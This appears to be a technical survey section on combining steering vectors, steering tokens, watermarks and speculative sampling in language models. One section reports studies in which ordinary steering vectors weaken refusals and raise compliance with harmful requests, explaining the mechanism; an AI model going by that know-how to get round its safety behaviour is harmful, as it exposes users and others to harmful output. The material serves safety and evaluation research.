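If a developer adds two steering vectors, v₁ and v₂, to the hidden state h at the same layer with coefficients c₁ and c₂, the result is h + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ in either order. At different layers, the result depends on which vector the developer adds first, because the layers in between process that vector before the second one is added.

Steering vectors that commute can still interfere. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the steering vectors for "concise" and "expert" tones in Llama 3.2 3B, and 0.46 between those for "casual" and "empathetic". (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite.) When two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of r, their sum extends 1 + r along each of them. Adding "concise" to "expert" at this length therefore leaves 55% of the push in each direction, while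 adding "casual" to "empathetic" gives 146%.

Vector length also matters, because the longest vector dominates a plain sum. In a second set of vectors, for personality traits, the longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times as long at layer 14. Which trait had the longest vector depended on the layer.

*GEMS* (Deng, 2026) tested the effect of too much total steering by adding three vectors, labelled empathy, accountability and minimalism, at 12 consecutive layers of Qwen3.5 4B. The activations grew to as much as 3.4 times their usual length. The probability of the most likely next token fell from 43% to 11%, entropy rose from 3.37 to 7.37, and the model wrote nonsense.

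Each vector also lost influence, with its cosine with the final activation falling from about 0.65 when Deng used it alone to about 0.40 when Deng used all three. Deng attributes this to overlap between the vectors, whose pairwise cosines were 0.74 to 0.87. But the sum of three equally long vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.8 has a cosine of 0.93 with each of them, so overlap alone should not cause such a large drop. The later layers' response to an oversized total seems a more likely cause, and the two problems may be less independent than Deng suggests.

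Deng's remedy makes the vectors perpendicular to one another and restores the original length after adding them. When steered this way with three vectors unrelated to mathematics, the model solved 98% of school mathematics problems, compared with 92% without steering and 4% with plain addition. The drop to 4% is real, but the six-point gain over the unsteered model is probably noise.

Another option is to apply each vector at its own layer. According to *SYNC* (2026), earlier work found that behaviours interfere with one another less this way than when merged into one vector. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested this arrangement and three other ways of combining up to four writing-style vectors. On two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the requested styles became much weaker under all four methods as the number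 of vectors grew. Some styles also weakened when a single vector was used on emails and summaries instead of general questions, so a strength tuned on one task may be wrong for another even when only one vector is used.

### Measured results for combined behaviours

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) train an artificial input token for each behaviour, such as "answer in Spanish" or "use 10 to 50 words", and another that means "and". These tokens follow the prompt like extra words, so nothing is added to the activations, and the model's weights stay fixed. The table shows how often Qwen3 8B met all the requirements at once. "New" means that the combination included at least one behaviour that was not used to train the "and" token.

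| Method | Two behaviours | Two, new | Three behaviours | Three, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation vectors | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Merged weight adapters | 81.5% | 44.8% | 58.4% | 17.6% |
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Steering tokens | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% |
| Tokens and instructions | 92.2% | 76.3% | 87.9% | 62.9% |

The tokens beat written instructions by about 5 points on new combinations and roughly tied with them on familiar ones. The order of the tokens still matters. With three behaviours, the best and worst orders differed by an average of 25.5 points, compared with 18.1 for written instructions.

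The near-zero scores for activation vectors are weak evidence about the effect of combining them. A judge model rated the quality of their output 1.1 out of 5, so the text was already broken, and the main comparison has no score for a single vector. Each vector might have failed just as badly alone, since exact word counts and fixed languages are hard to achieve with this kind of steering.

Kunda and colleagues got better results from summed vectors by deriving them differently. They first train a small weight adapter for each behaviour. They then calculate how a hidden layer changes as the adapter's strength rises from zero, and average that change over many prompts to get a vector. Before this step, they train correction terms for each combination of adapters, with the target

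log q = log p₀ + Σₖ sₖ(log pₖ − log p₀)

where p₀ is the original model's prediction and pₖ the prediction with adapter k. In other words, they train the adapters to combine as fixed logit bonuses do.

Their three behaviours were heavy use of analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They generated 100 outputs per method for every on-or-off combination of the three, and a classifier checked whether each requested behaviour was present.

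| Model | First-order steering | Best other method | Ordinary contrast vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 64.7% | 25.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5% | 39.2% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 32.0% | 31.3% | 26.2% |
| Average | 46.4% | 30.3% | 27.4% |

Most of the lead comes from one model. On Gemma the gap is 0.7 points, and the new method produced the requested analogies only 0.5% of the time. Merging the adapters without turning them into vectors averaged 79.9%, so a constant vector at one layer reproduces only part of what the weight changes can do.

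The design includes all eight combinations needed to test for interactions. But the published figures average single behaviours together with pairs and triples, so they don't show how much each behaviour weakens when another is added.

### Harmless vectors that weaken refusals

A steering vector can also change behaviours it was not meant to affect. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two vectors that a developer might use for ordinary reasons. The first made the model more willing to answer, and they derived it from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusal and a helpful reply. The second made the model write valid JSON, and they derived it from prompts with and without an instruction to use that format.

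Both vectors had the intended effect on all three models tested (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B). Gemma's refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of its outputs that were valid JSON rose from 69% to 81%.

Both vectors also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, even when nobody tried to get around the safeguards. On 400 such requests, the first vector raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5% on Llama 3. The JSON vector, which has no obvious connection with safety, raised it from 0% to 11.5% on Llama 2. The steered models were also easier to attack.

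To find where the change happens, Xiong and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions at each position of the same fixed answers. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. It was highest at the first few tokens and then quickly settled at a lower level. Because the text was fixed, prefix drift can't explain this pattern.

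The early peak fits the idea that a model's first few words determine whether it refuses or answers. It is not conclusive, because the fixed texts were answers that complied with harmful requests, and once such an answer has begun, the steered and unsteered models' predictions differ little. The divergence also measures only the size of a change, not its direction, although the sample outputs show compliant openings replacing refusals.

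Xiong and colleagues explain the side effect with a simple model of refusal. Suppose a model refuses when the score w·h exceeds a threshold, where w is a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Steering adds c·(w·v) to the score. A JSON vector that points even slightly against w lowers the score of every harmful prompt, so those just above the threshold fall below it. As evidence, they reduced the activations to a two-dimensional map, where 60.8% of harmful prompts crossed to the harmless side under the first vector and 58.2% under the JSON vector. The map is a poor guide to the size of the effect, because such maps distort distances and the two percentages are nearly equal even though the first vector reduced refusals more.

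The paper calls steering a "force multiplier" for attacks. For Llama 2 and the JSON vector, applying the four-condition formula to the published rates gives an interaction of +0.25 percentage points, or one request in 400. The combination is more dangerous than either part alone, but measured in percentage points, these figures show almost no harm beyond the sum of the two effects.

Other steering vectors can also cause this harm. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that a vector derived from one narrow unsafe task can cause harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

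Xiong and colleagues had some early success with a vector built from a mixture of harmless and harmful prompts, which kept most of the benefit and weakened refusals less. They advise developers to repeat their safety tests whenever they change a vector, its layer or its strength. The same advice would apply to changes to the other controls, since a vector that passed its tests without a watermark may behave differently with one.

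### Steering as the watermark

Steering might also work as a watermark. If a developer steers a model in a secret direction, the text may keep a trace of that direction even after someone rewords every sentence. Pletenev tested this on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, with directions for formality, sentiment and complexity, and a random direction as a control. The detector ran each text through the unsteered model and used a trained classifier to look for the trace in its activations.

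The main measure was AUC, the probability that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance. Pletenev compared settings that kept perplexity within 1.15 times its normal level. After a program paraphrased each sentence separately, KGW had an AUC of 0.81 on Llama, and the best steering direction had 0.65. A stronger program that rewrote several sentences at a time reduced these to 0.65 and 0.59. On Qwen, the stronger program left both methods near chance, at 0.56 for KGW and 0.59 for steering.

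The random direction was as easy to detect as the meaningful ones. At a strength of 0.4, meaning a shift 40% as long as the activation, it scored 0.86 on Llama, compared with 0.70 for formality. But the random direction also did more damage, so this comparison is not quite fair. It nearly doubled perplexity on Llama, while formality raised it by 23%, and it destroyed the text on Qwen. Among the fluent settings on Llama, the random direction scored 0.61, between complexity at 0.59 and sentiment at 0.65. This result still supports Pletenev's conclusion that the detector mostly picks up a general disturbance rather than a meaning that survives paraphrase.

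Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had much more success in *LLM Self-Recognition*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B with random vectors in which 99.7% of the entries were zero, so each vector changed only about 12 of the 4,096 numbers in an activation. A classifier trying to tell which of two such vectors had been used to generate a text reached an F1 score of 99.1%, or 89.3% after strong paraphrasing.

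The two studies differ enough to explain much of the disagreement. Ardoin and colleagues used texts of up to 512 tokens, while Pletenev's had at most 150. Ardoin and colleagues also used larger models, and their score fell to about 85% with Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks differed too, because distinguishing two steered versions from each other does not require distinguishing either from ordinary output.

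Ardoin and colleagues also report that their signature survives paraphrasing better than KGW, but that test compared steered text with human writing. They also show that Llama's activations separate its unsteered summaries from human ones almost perfectly. The detector can therefore succeed by recognising machine-written text, and paraphrased text is still machine-written. When they paraphrased the human texts too, their method became less accurate, while KGW's accuracy barely changed.

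A signature of this kind also lacks KGW's guarantee on false alarms, because its detector learns from examples. The detector needs access to the model's activations, and it did little better than guessing on texts from a different model family. Steering also lowered accuracy on a broad exam, from 65.9% to 65.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 74.2% to 70.1% for Ministral 3 8B.

### An ordinary watermark on steered text

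Some kinds of steering may also make logit watermarks such as KGW or SynthID-Text harder to detect. In Pletenev's experiments on Qwen, moderate steering towards formal or complex language made the text more predictable, with perplexity at 0.72 to 0.90 times its normal level. Predictable text leaves a watermark less room to influence which tokens are chosen. The effect on detection is an inference, because Pletenev did not apply a watermark to steered text.

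Perplexity can be used to estimate how much entropy steering removes, which leaves less room for other controls. The base model's average surprise at a steered text cannot be lower than the entropy of the steered predictions. A perplexity ratio of 0.72 means the surprise fell by 0.33 nats per token. Pletenev's top-p filter of 0.9 could account for up to 0.11 of that. If the base model saw the prompt when it scored the text, the entropy must therefore have fallen by at least 0.22 nats per token. At a ratio of 0.90, the same calculation does not show that entropy fell.

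Most steering on Llama, however, raised perplexity, and Deng's three vectors more than doubled entropy, although the resulting text was useless. Whether steering increases or reduces the entropy available to a watermark probably depends on the model, the vector and the steering strength.

Strong steering can also distort watermark detection by making the model repeat itself. At one setting on Qwen, a tenth of the texts became repetitive loops, though average perplexity stayed close to normal. Such loops can cause the detector to flag text that has no watermark, as described earlier.

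The watermark may affect steering in turn. Suppose a formatting vector lowers the chance of refusing a harmful request from 95% to 70%, and the first word determines whether the model refuses. A KGW key with δ = 2 that happens to favour "Sure" over "I" would then lower that chance further.

| Chance of refusal | No steering | Formatting vector |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 95% | 70% |
| KGW with this key | 72% | 24% |

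The separate losses are 25 and 23 points, but the combined loss is 71, which is 23 points more than their sum (an interaction of −23). The average interaction over all keys that make a quarter of the vocabulary green is only about −0.5 points, so nearly all of the −23 comes from this particular key.

No published experiment appears to measure how well KGW or SynthID-Text watermarks can be detected under safety steering. The test would need four conditions, with the safety vector and the watermark each on or off, and the same watermark strength throughout. It would also need many keys, several steering strengths and a random vector that changes perplexity as much as the safety vector does. The random vector would show whether any loss of detectability comes from safety steering in particular or from disturbing the model at all.

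Experiments that combine steering with watermarking would have to record the watermark detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, and the length of each answer. Length matters because a steering vector that increases refusals also produces more short, formulaic replies, in which any watermark is hard to detect. Reporting results separately for refusals and full answers would keep this effect from being mistaken for damage to the watermark. Scoring fixed texts as well would show how much of any change comes from prefix drift.

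An experiment would need about 700 independent texts per condition to have an 80% chance of finding a drop in the detection rate from 90% to 85%. To have the same chance of finding a 5-point interaction in a refusal rate near 50%, it would need about 3,100 per condition.

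## Second watermarks and speculative sampling

Steering and grounding change the probabilities that a watermark receives. A second watermark interferes with the first because both influence the random choice of each token. Speculative sampling, a common way to speed up generation, interferes in a similar way because it adds random choices that the detector may be unable to reconstruct.

### Two marks in every token

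Cocktail, the tamper-detecting scheme described earlier (Feng et al., August 2026), uses tournament sampling with two keys to put both a robust and a fragile watermark in every token. The robust watermark's seed depends only on the preceding token, so changing one word affects only the seeds next to it. The fragile watermark's seed depends on the whole text so far, so the same change alters every later seed. Cocktail ignores differences that readers can't see, such as extra spaces, when it computes the seeds.

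At each step, the sampler starts from the model's probabilities and adjusts them in 30 rounds. In round i, a key makes each token green or red at random, and the sampler sets

pᵢ(x) = pᵢ₋₁(x)·(1 + gᵢ(x) − qᵢ)

where gᵢ(x) is 1 if token x is green and 0 if it is red, and qᵢ is the total probability of the green tokens before the round. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50% and only "grey" is green. Then "grey" rises to 75% and "overcast" falls to 25%. The multiplier averages 1 over all keys, so the rounds preserve the distribution. After the last round, the sampler draws the token.

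The 1:1 version uses the robust key in odd rounds and the fragile key in even rounds. The 4:1 version uses the fragile key in every fifth round.

The two marks share one supply of entropy. The chance that the chosen token is green in a given round is, on average,

1/2 + (1 − Σp²)/4

where p stands for the probabilities just before that round. Each round raises Σp² on average and so, as noted earlier, leaves less for the next one, which here may belong to the other mark. The table follows an evenly balanced choice between two words through four rounds of the 1:1 version.

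| Round | Mark | Average 1 − Σp² before the round | Chosen token is green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robust | 0.500 | 62.5% |
| 2 | Fragile | 0.438 | 60.9% |
| 3 | Robust | 0.389 | 59.7% |
| 4 | Fragile | 0.347 | 58.7% |

After 100 such choices, the expected z is 3.1 for the robust mark and 2.8 for the fragile one. Either mark alone would reach 3.3 with two rounds and 4.2 with all four. The fragile mark loses more because it always goes second.

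The marks also interfere through their seeds. Cocktail masks repeated contexts as SynthID-Text does, and it skips a token for both marks if either seed has already occurred. The fragile seed keeps growing and shouldn't repeat, but the robust seed is a single token, and a token like "the" may occur a dozen times on a page. Whenever the robust seed repeats, Cocktail skips a token for the fragile mark too.

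Giving each token to only one mark avoids the shared rounds but works worse. The detector can't determine which token carries which mark, so it has to score every token under both keys, and half the scores for each mark are noise. When Feng and colleagues tried this, the robust mark's average z fell from 9.4 to 6.1, and its detection rate in 50-token texts fell from 98.3% to 86.0%.

### Detection with one mark and with two

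The main test used Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 4B on two sets of prompts, with 500 texts for each combination. The table shows averages over the four combinations, with thresholds set for a 1% false alarm rate. SynthID-Text represents the robust mark used on its own, because it uses the same kind of tournament and the same one-token seed for all 30 rounds.

| Test | Robust mark alone | Cocktail 1:1 | Cocktail 2:1 | Cocktail 4:1 |
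|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark found in unedited text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mark found after paraphrasing | 88% | 81% | 86% | 88% |
| Mark found after translation to French and back | 95% | 87% | 91% | 93% |
| Tampering found after a change of sentiment | 8% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| Tampering found after random word changes | 8% | 99% | 95% | 94% |

Sharing entropy between the two watermarks weakens detection only in edited text. The detector scored 300 tokens generated at a temperature of 1.0, which gave both watermarks plenty of entropy. Shorter or more predictable answers would provide less, and detection could then weaken in unedited text as well.

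The main comparison has no run with the fragile mark alone, so it can't show how much the robust mark weakens the fragile one. The loss is probably small at these lengths, since the fragile mark still exposes at least 94% of tampered texts on average with only 6 of the 30 rounds in the 4:1 version.

The fragile score's main weakness is that it barely falls when an edit comes near the end of a text. If someone changes token 280 of a 300-token text, the first 279 seeds are still intact. Feng and colleagues suggest scoring the last part of a text separately, but leave this to future work.

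An earlier scheme, Bileve, pairs a statistical mark with a digital signature that must match exactly. In one test, the signature check failed on 91.1% of unmodified texts because retokenizing the finished text didn't always reproduce the original tokens. Cocktail's fragile mark tolerates a few mismatches because it is checked by comparing a score with a threshold.

Overlapping logit-based watermarks can make each other harder to detect when they are added in succession, for example when one model rewrites another's text. Cocktail's results don't measure this, because the same sampler embeds both watermarks at once.

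### How speculative sampling works

A large model normally runs once for every token. In speculative sampling, a small, fast model drafts several tokens ahead. The large model then computes its own probabilities for all those positions in a single run and accepts or rejects the drafted tokens in order.

Let P be the large model's distribution at one position and Q the small model's. The sampler accepts a drafted token w with probability min(1, P(w)/Q(w)). If it rejects w, it discards the remaining drafted tokens and draws a replacement for w from the tokens where P exceeds Q, with probability proportional to P − Q. If it accepts every drafted token, it samples one more from the large model.

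Suppose P gives "overcast" 50%, "grey" 30% and "windy" 20%, while Q gives them 30%, 50% and 20%. The sampler always accepts "overcast" and "windy". It accepts "grey" 60% of the time and otherwise replaces it with "overcast". The final probabilities match P exactly. Adding the smaller of the two probabilities for each word gives the share of drafts accepted, 30% + 30% + 20% = 80%. No rule that preserves P can accept a higher share with one draft.

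At that rate, one run of the large model produces 3.4 tokens on average, assuming four drafted tokens per run and independent acceptance at each position. The timings in *Speculative Decoding* show that running the large model to check the drafts takes most of the time. The acceptance rate matters because the work on rejected tokens is wasted.

This method is easy to combine with a green-list watermark. The large model adds the green bonus to its logits, and speculative sampling reproduces the resulting distribution, so the watermark keeps its full strength. The small model should get the same bonus to keep the acceptance rate high. If both models consider two words equally likely and only one word is green, a bonus of 2 on the large model alone lowers acceptance from 100% to 62%.

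### Why keyed choices create a trade-off

The Gumbel watermark is harder to combine with drafting because its key determines the token. *Inevitable Trade-off between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency for Language Models* (Hu and Huang, 2024) describes two ways to do it.

The strength-first method gives both models the same keyed numbers. The output is always the token that the large model's keyed draw would pick, and a draft is accepted if it matches that token. The text therefore carries the full watermark. But in the three-word example, the method accepts only 76.7% of drafts, compared with 80% for ordinary speculative sampling. The rate is lower because each model's draw doesn't depend on the other's distribution, whereas the ordinary rule can use both distributions to decide whether to keep a draft.

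The speed-first method uses the key to draft a word, then accepts or rejects the draft by the ordinary random rule. This restores the 80%. But half of all keys make the small model draft "grey", and whether the output is then "grey" or "overcast" depends on a random number that the detector can't reconstruct. The watermark is weaker because the key alone no longer determines the output.

Hu and Huang proved that this conflict is unavoidable under their definitions. They count a watermark's strength as maintained only if, for every key, the output has exactly the same distribution as it would under the original watermark. No method can both meet this condition and reach the highest acceptance rate for every pair of models.

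### The trade-off curve

That definition is all or nothing, so it can't distinguish a slightly weakened watermark from one that has almost disappeared. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Trade-off between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency*, replace it with a quantity. (Several of them also ran the temperature tests described earlier.) If P_ζ is the distribution of the output under key ζ, and the watermark preserves P on average, its strength is

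WS = E_ζ[KL(P_ζ ‖ P)] = H(P) − E_ζ[H(P_ζ)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and H is entropy. Strength is therefore the entropy that knowing the key removes. It reaches its maximum, H(P), when the key fully determines the token. The Gumbel watermark reaches this maximum, while tournament sampling approaches it as the number of rounds grows.

Strength also determines how much text a detector needs. Even an ideal detector that knows the model's probabilities needs about ln(1/α)/WS tokens to reach a p-value of α. Efficiency here means the average acceptance rate. The next table applies both definitions to the three-word example, assuming that every token is such a choice. Its last row shows the remedy He and colleagues propose.

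| Method | Drafts accepted | Strength, in nats | Tokens for p = 1%, ideal detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength-first | 76.7% | 1.03 | 4.5 |
| Speed-first | 80% | 0.69 | 6.6 |
| Keyed acceptance | 80% | 1.03 | 4.5 |

The trade-off curve gives the greatest strength available at each required acceptance rate r:

L(r) = max WS, subject to an acceptance rate of at least r

To draw the trade-off curve between watermark strength and acceptance rate, He and colleagues mixed watermarked and ordinary sampling in varying proportions, for both the small and the large model. On simulated pairs of distributions, the curves slope down as expected. The speculative version of SynthID-Text gave a stronger watermark than Hu and Huang's method at the same acceptance rate, but neither maximized both quantities at once. With 30 tournament rounds instead of infinitely many, SynthID-Text fell below the Gumbel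 watermark.

### Keyed acceptance

To get maximum watermark strength and maximum acceptance together, He and colleagues also use a key to generate the random number that decides whether a draft token is accepted. The keys then determine the draft, the decision and any replacement, so the detector can recompute all the randomness. He and colleagues prove that this method achieves both maximums and preserves P on average.

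Detection remains difficult because a token may come from the small model's keyed draw or the large model's, and the detector has to infer which draw's number to score. It can recompute the number u that decided acceptance, but not the threshold P(w)/Q(w) that u had to fall below, because it has neither model's probabilities. To choose which number to score, the detector for the Gumbel watermark uses a fixed cut-off for u, tuned on sample texts, and the one for SynthID-Text uses a small trained network.

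The tests used two pairs of models, including a 68-million-parameter model drafting for Llama 7B. The number of accepted tokens matched that of ordinary speculative sampling. At a 1% false-alarm rate, detectors that used u caught more watermarked texts than detectors that ignored it. They still did worse than an ideal detector that always had the correct number to use, though the gap was small at 200 tokens.

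### Several drafts at once

*Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) takes the strength-first approach and makes up for its lower acceptance rate with more drafts. A Poisson process is a stream of events that arrive at random times. A key generates one stream for each token, and a token with a higher probability gets earlier arrivals. The large model's token is the first to arrive under P. The small model uses the same keyed streams, rescaled to Q, and takes the first B arrivals as its drafts. The sampler accepts if the large model's token is among them.

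With one draft, this is equivalent to the Gumbel watermark with shared random numbers, so the example gives 76.7% again. Their theorem guarantees at least 91% with two drafts and 98.7% with four. The output is always the large model's own keyed choice, so the detector needs only one number per token.

(The paper also gives (1 − d)/(1 + d) as a ceiling on agreement when neither model knows the other's distribution, where d is 1 minus the highest acceptance rate. In the example, this would be 66.7%, which the actual 76.7% exceeds. The expression is a floor that shared random numbers guarantee, and no such method can guarantee more for every pair.)

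The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B summarising 1,000 news articles, with a 0.5-billion-parameter draft model. The speculative methods drafted four tokens ahead. Accepted tokens per step include the replacement or extra token, so the count is 1 without speculation. Evidence per token is the average negative logarithm of the p-value, divided by the number of tokens.

| Method | Accepted tokens per step | Evidence per token | Tokens per second |
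|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel watermark, no speculation | 1.00 | 0.048 | 33.4 |
| Speculation, no watermark | 2.51 | 0.002 | 23.2 |
| Speed-first | 2.53 | 0.014 | 12.6 |
| Keyed acceptance | 2.50 | 0.029 | 13.5 |
| Strength-first | 2.43 | 0.048 | 13.6 |
| Poisson, one draft | 2.45 | 0.050 | 23.1 |
| Poisson, two drafts | 2.80 | 0.051 | 25.1 |
| Poisson, four drafts | 3.12 | 0.051 | 27.5 |
| Poisson, eight drafts | 3.41 | 0.051 | 29.1 |

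If evidence built up at these average rates, reaching a p-value of 1% would take about 90 tokens with the Poisson method, 160 with keyed acceptance and 330 with the speed-first method. Unmarked text should score about 0.002 with or without speculation, so the four-condition formula gives an interaction of −0.034 for the speed-first method and close to zero for the Poisson method.

Across two pairs of models and two tasks, the strength-first method accepted 1% to 5% fewer tokens per step than unwatermarked speculation. The speed-first method maintained the number of accepted tokens but lost 70% to 80% of the watermark evidence. A provider restricted to one draft would therefore lose little speed by prioritizing watermark strength.

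In Liu and colleagues' curves of detection rate at 1% false alarms, the Poisson method follows the ordinary Gumbel watermark closely, and the two methods with random or keyed acceptance are weaker. Replacing the draft model or changing its temperature changed the Poisson method's detection rate by at most 1 point, compared with 6 to 11 points for keyed acceptance and 12 to 22 for the speed-first method. A provider using the Poisson method could therefore update its draft model without recalibrating the detector.

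### Whether the impossibility result still holds

Neither paper refutes Hu and Huang's theorem. He et al. avoid it by defining strength differently. Under keyed acceptance, the key determines the token, but not always the one the original watermark would have produced, so the method doesn't meet Hu and Huang's condition. The weaker evidence in the table suggests that this condition matters for practical detectors, even though an ideal detector would lose nothing.

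Liu and colleagues keep the original watermark and allow more drafts. They acknowledge that the theorem still applies for any fixed number of drafts, and their single-draft results agree with it. With one draft, the Poisson method accepted 2.45 tokens per step, fewer than the speed-first method's 2.53, although they describe the Poisson method as dominating both earlier methods.

With four drafts, the watermarked Poisson method accepted 3.12 tokens per step, about the same as the 3.11 of an earlier unwatermarked method. The earlier method may not be the fastest possible with four drafts, so matching it doesn't show that the watermark has no effect on speed. Running the Poisson method without a key would isolate the key's effect. With one draft, the method accepted 2.44 tokens per step without the key and 2.45 with it.

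Accepting more tokens did not always speed up generation. In the Qwen summarisation test, every speculative method in the table was slower than the watermark without speculation. With four drafts of four tokens each, the large model may have to evaluate 17 positions in one run instead of 5, and Liu and colleagues say that the method's bookkeeping also takes time. On the same task with Vicuna 7B and a much smaller draft model, the watermark alone generated 37 tokens per second, and the Poisson method with two drafts generated 52. Using eight drafts instead of two raised accepted tokens from 2.42 to 2.90 but reduced the speed to 41 tokens per second.
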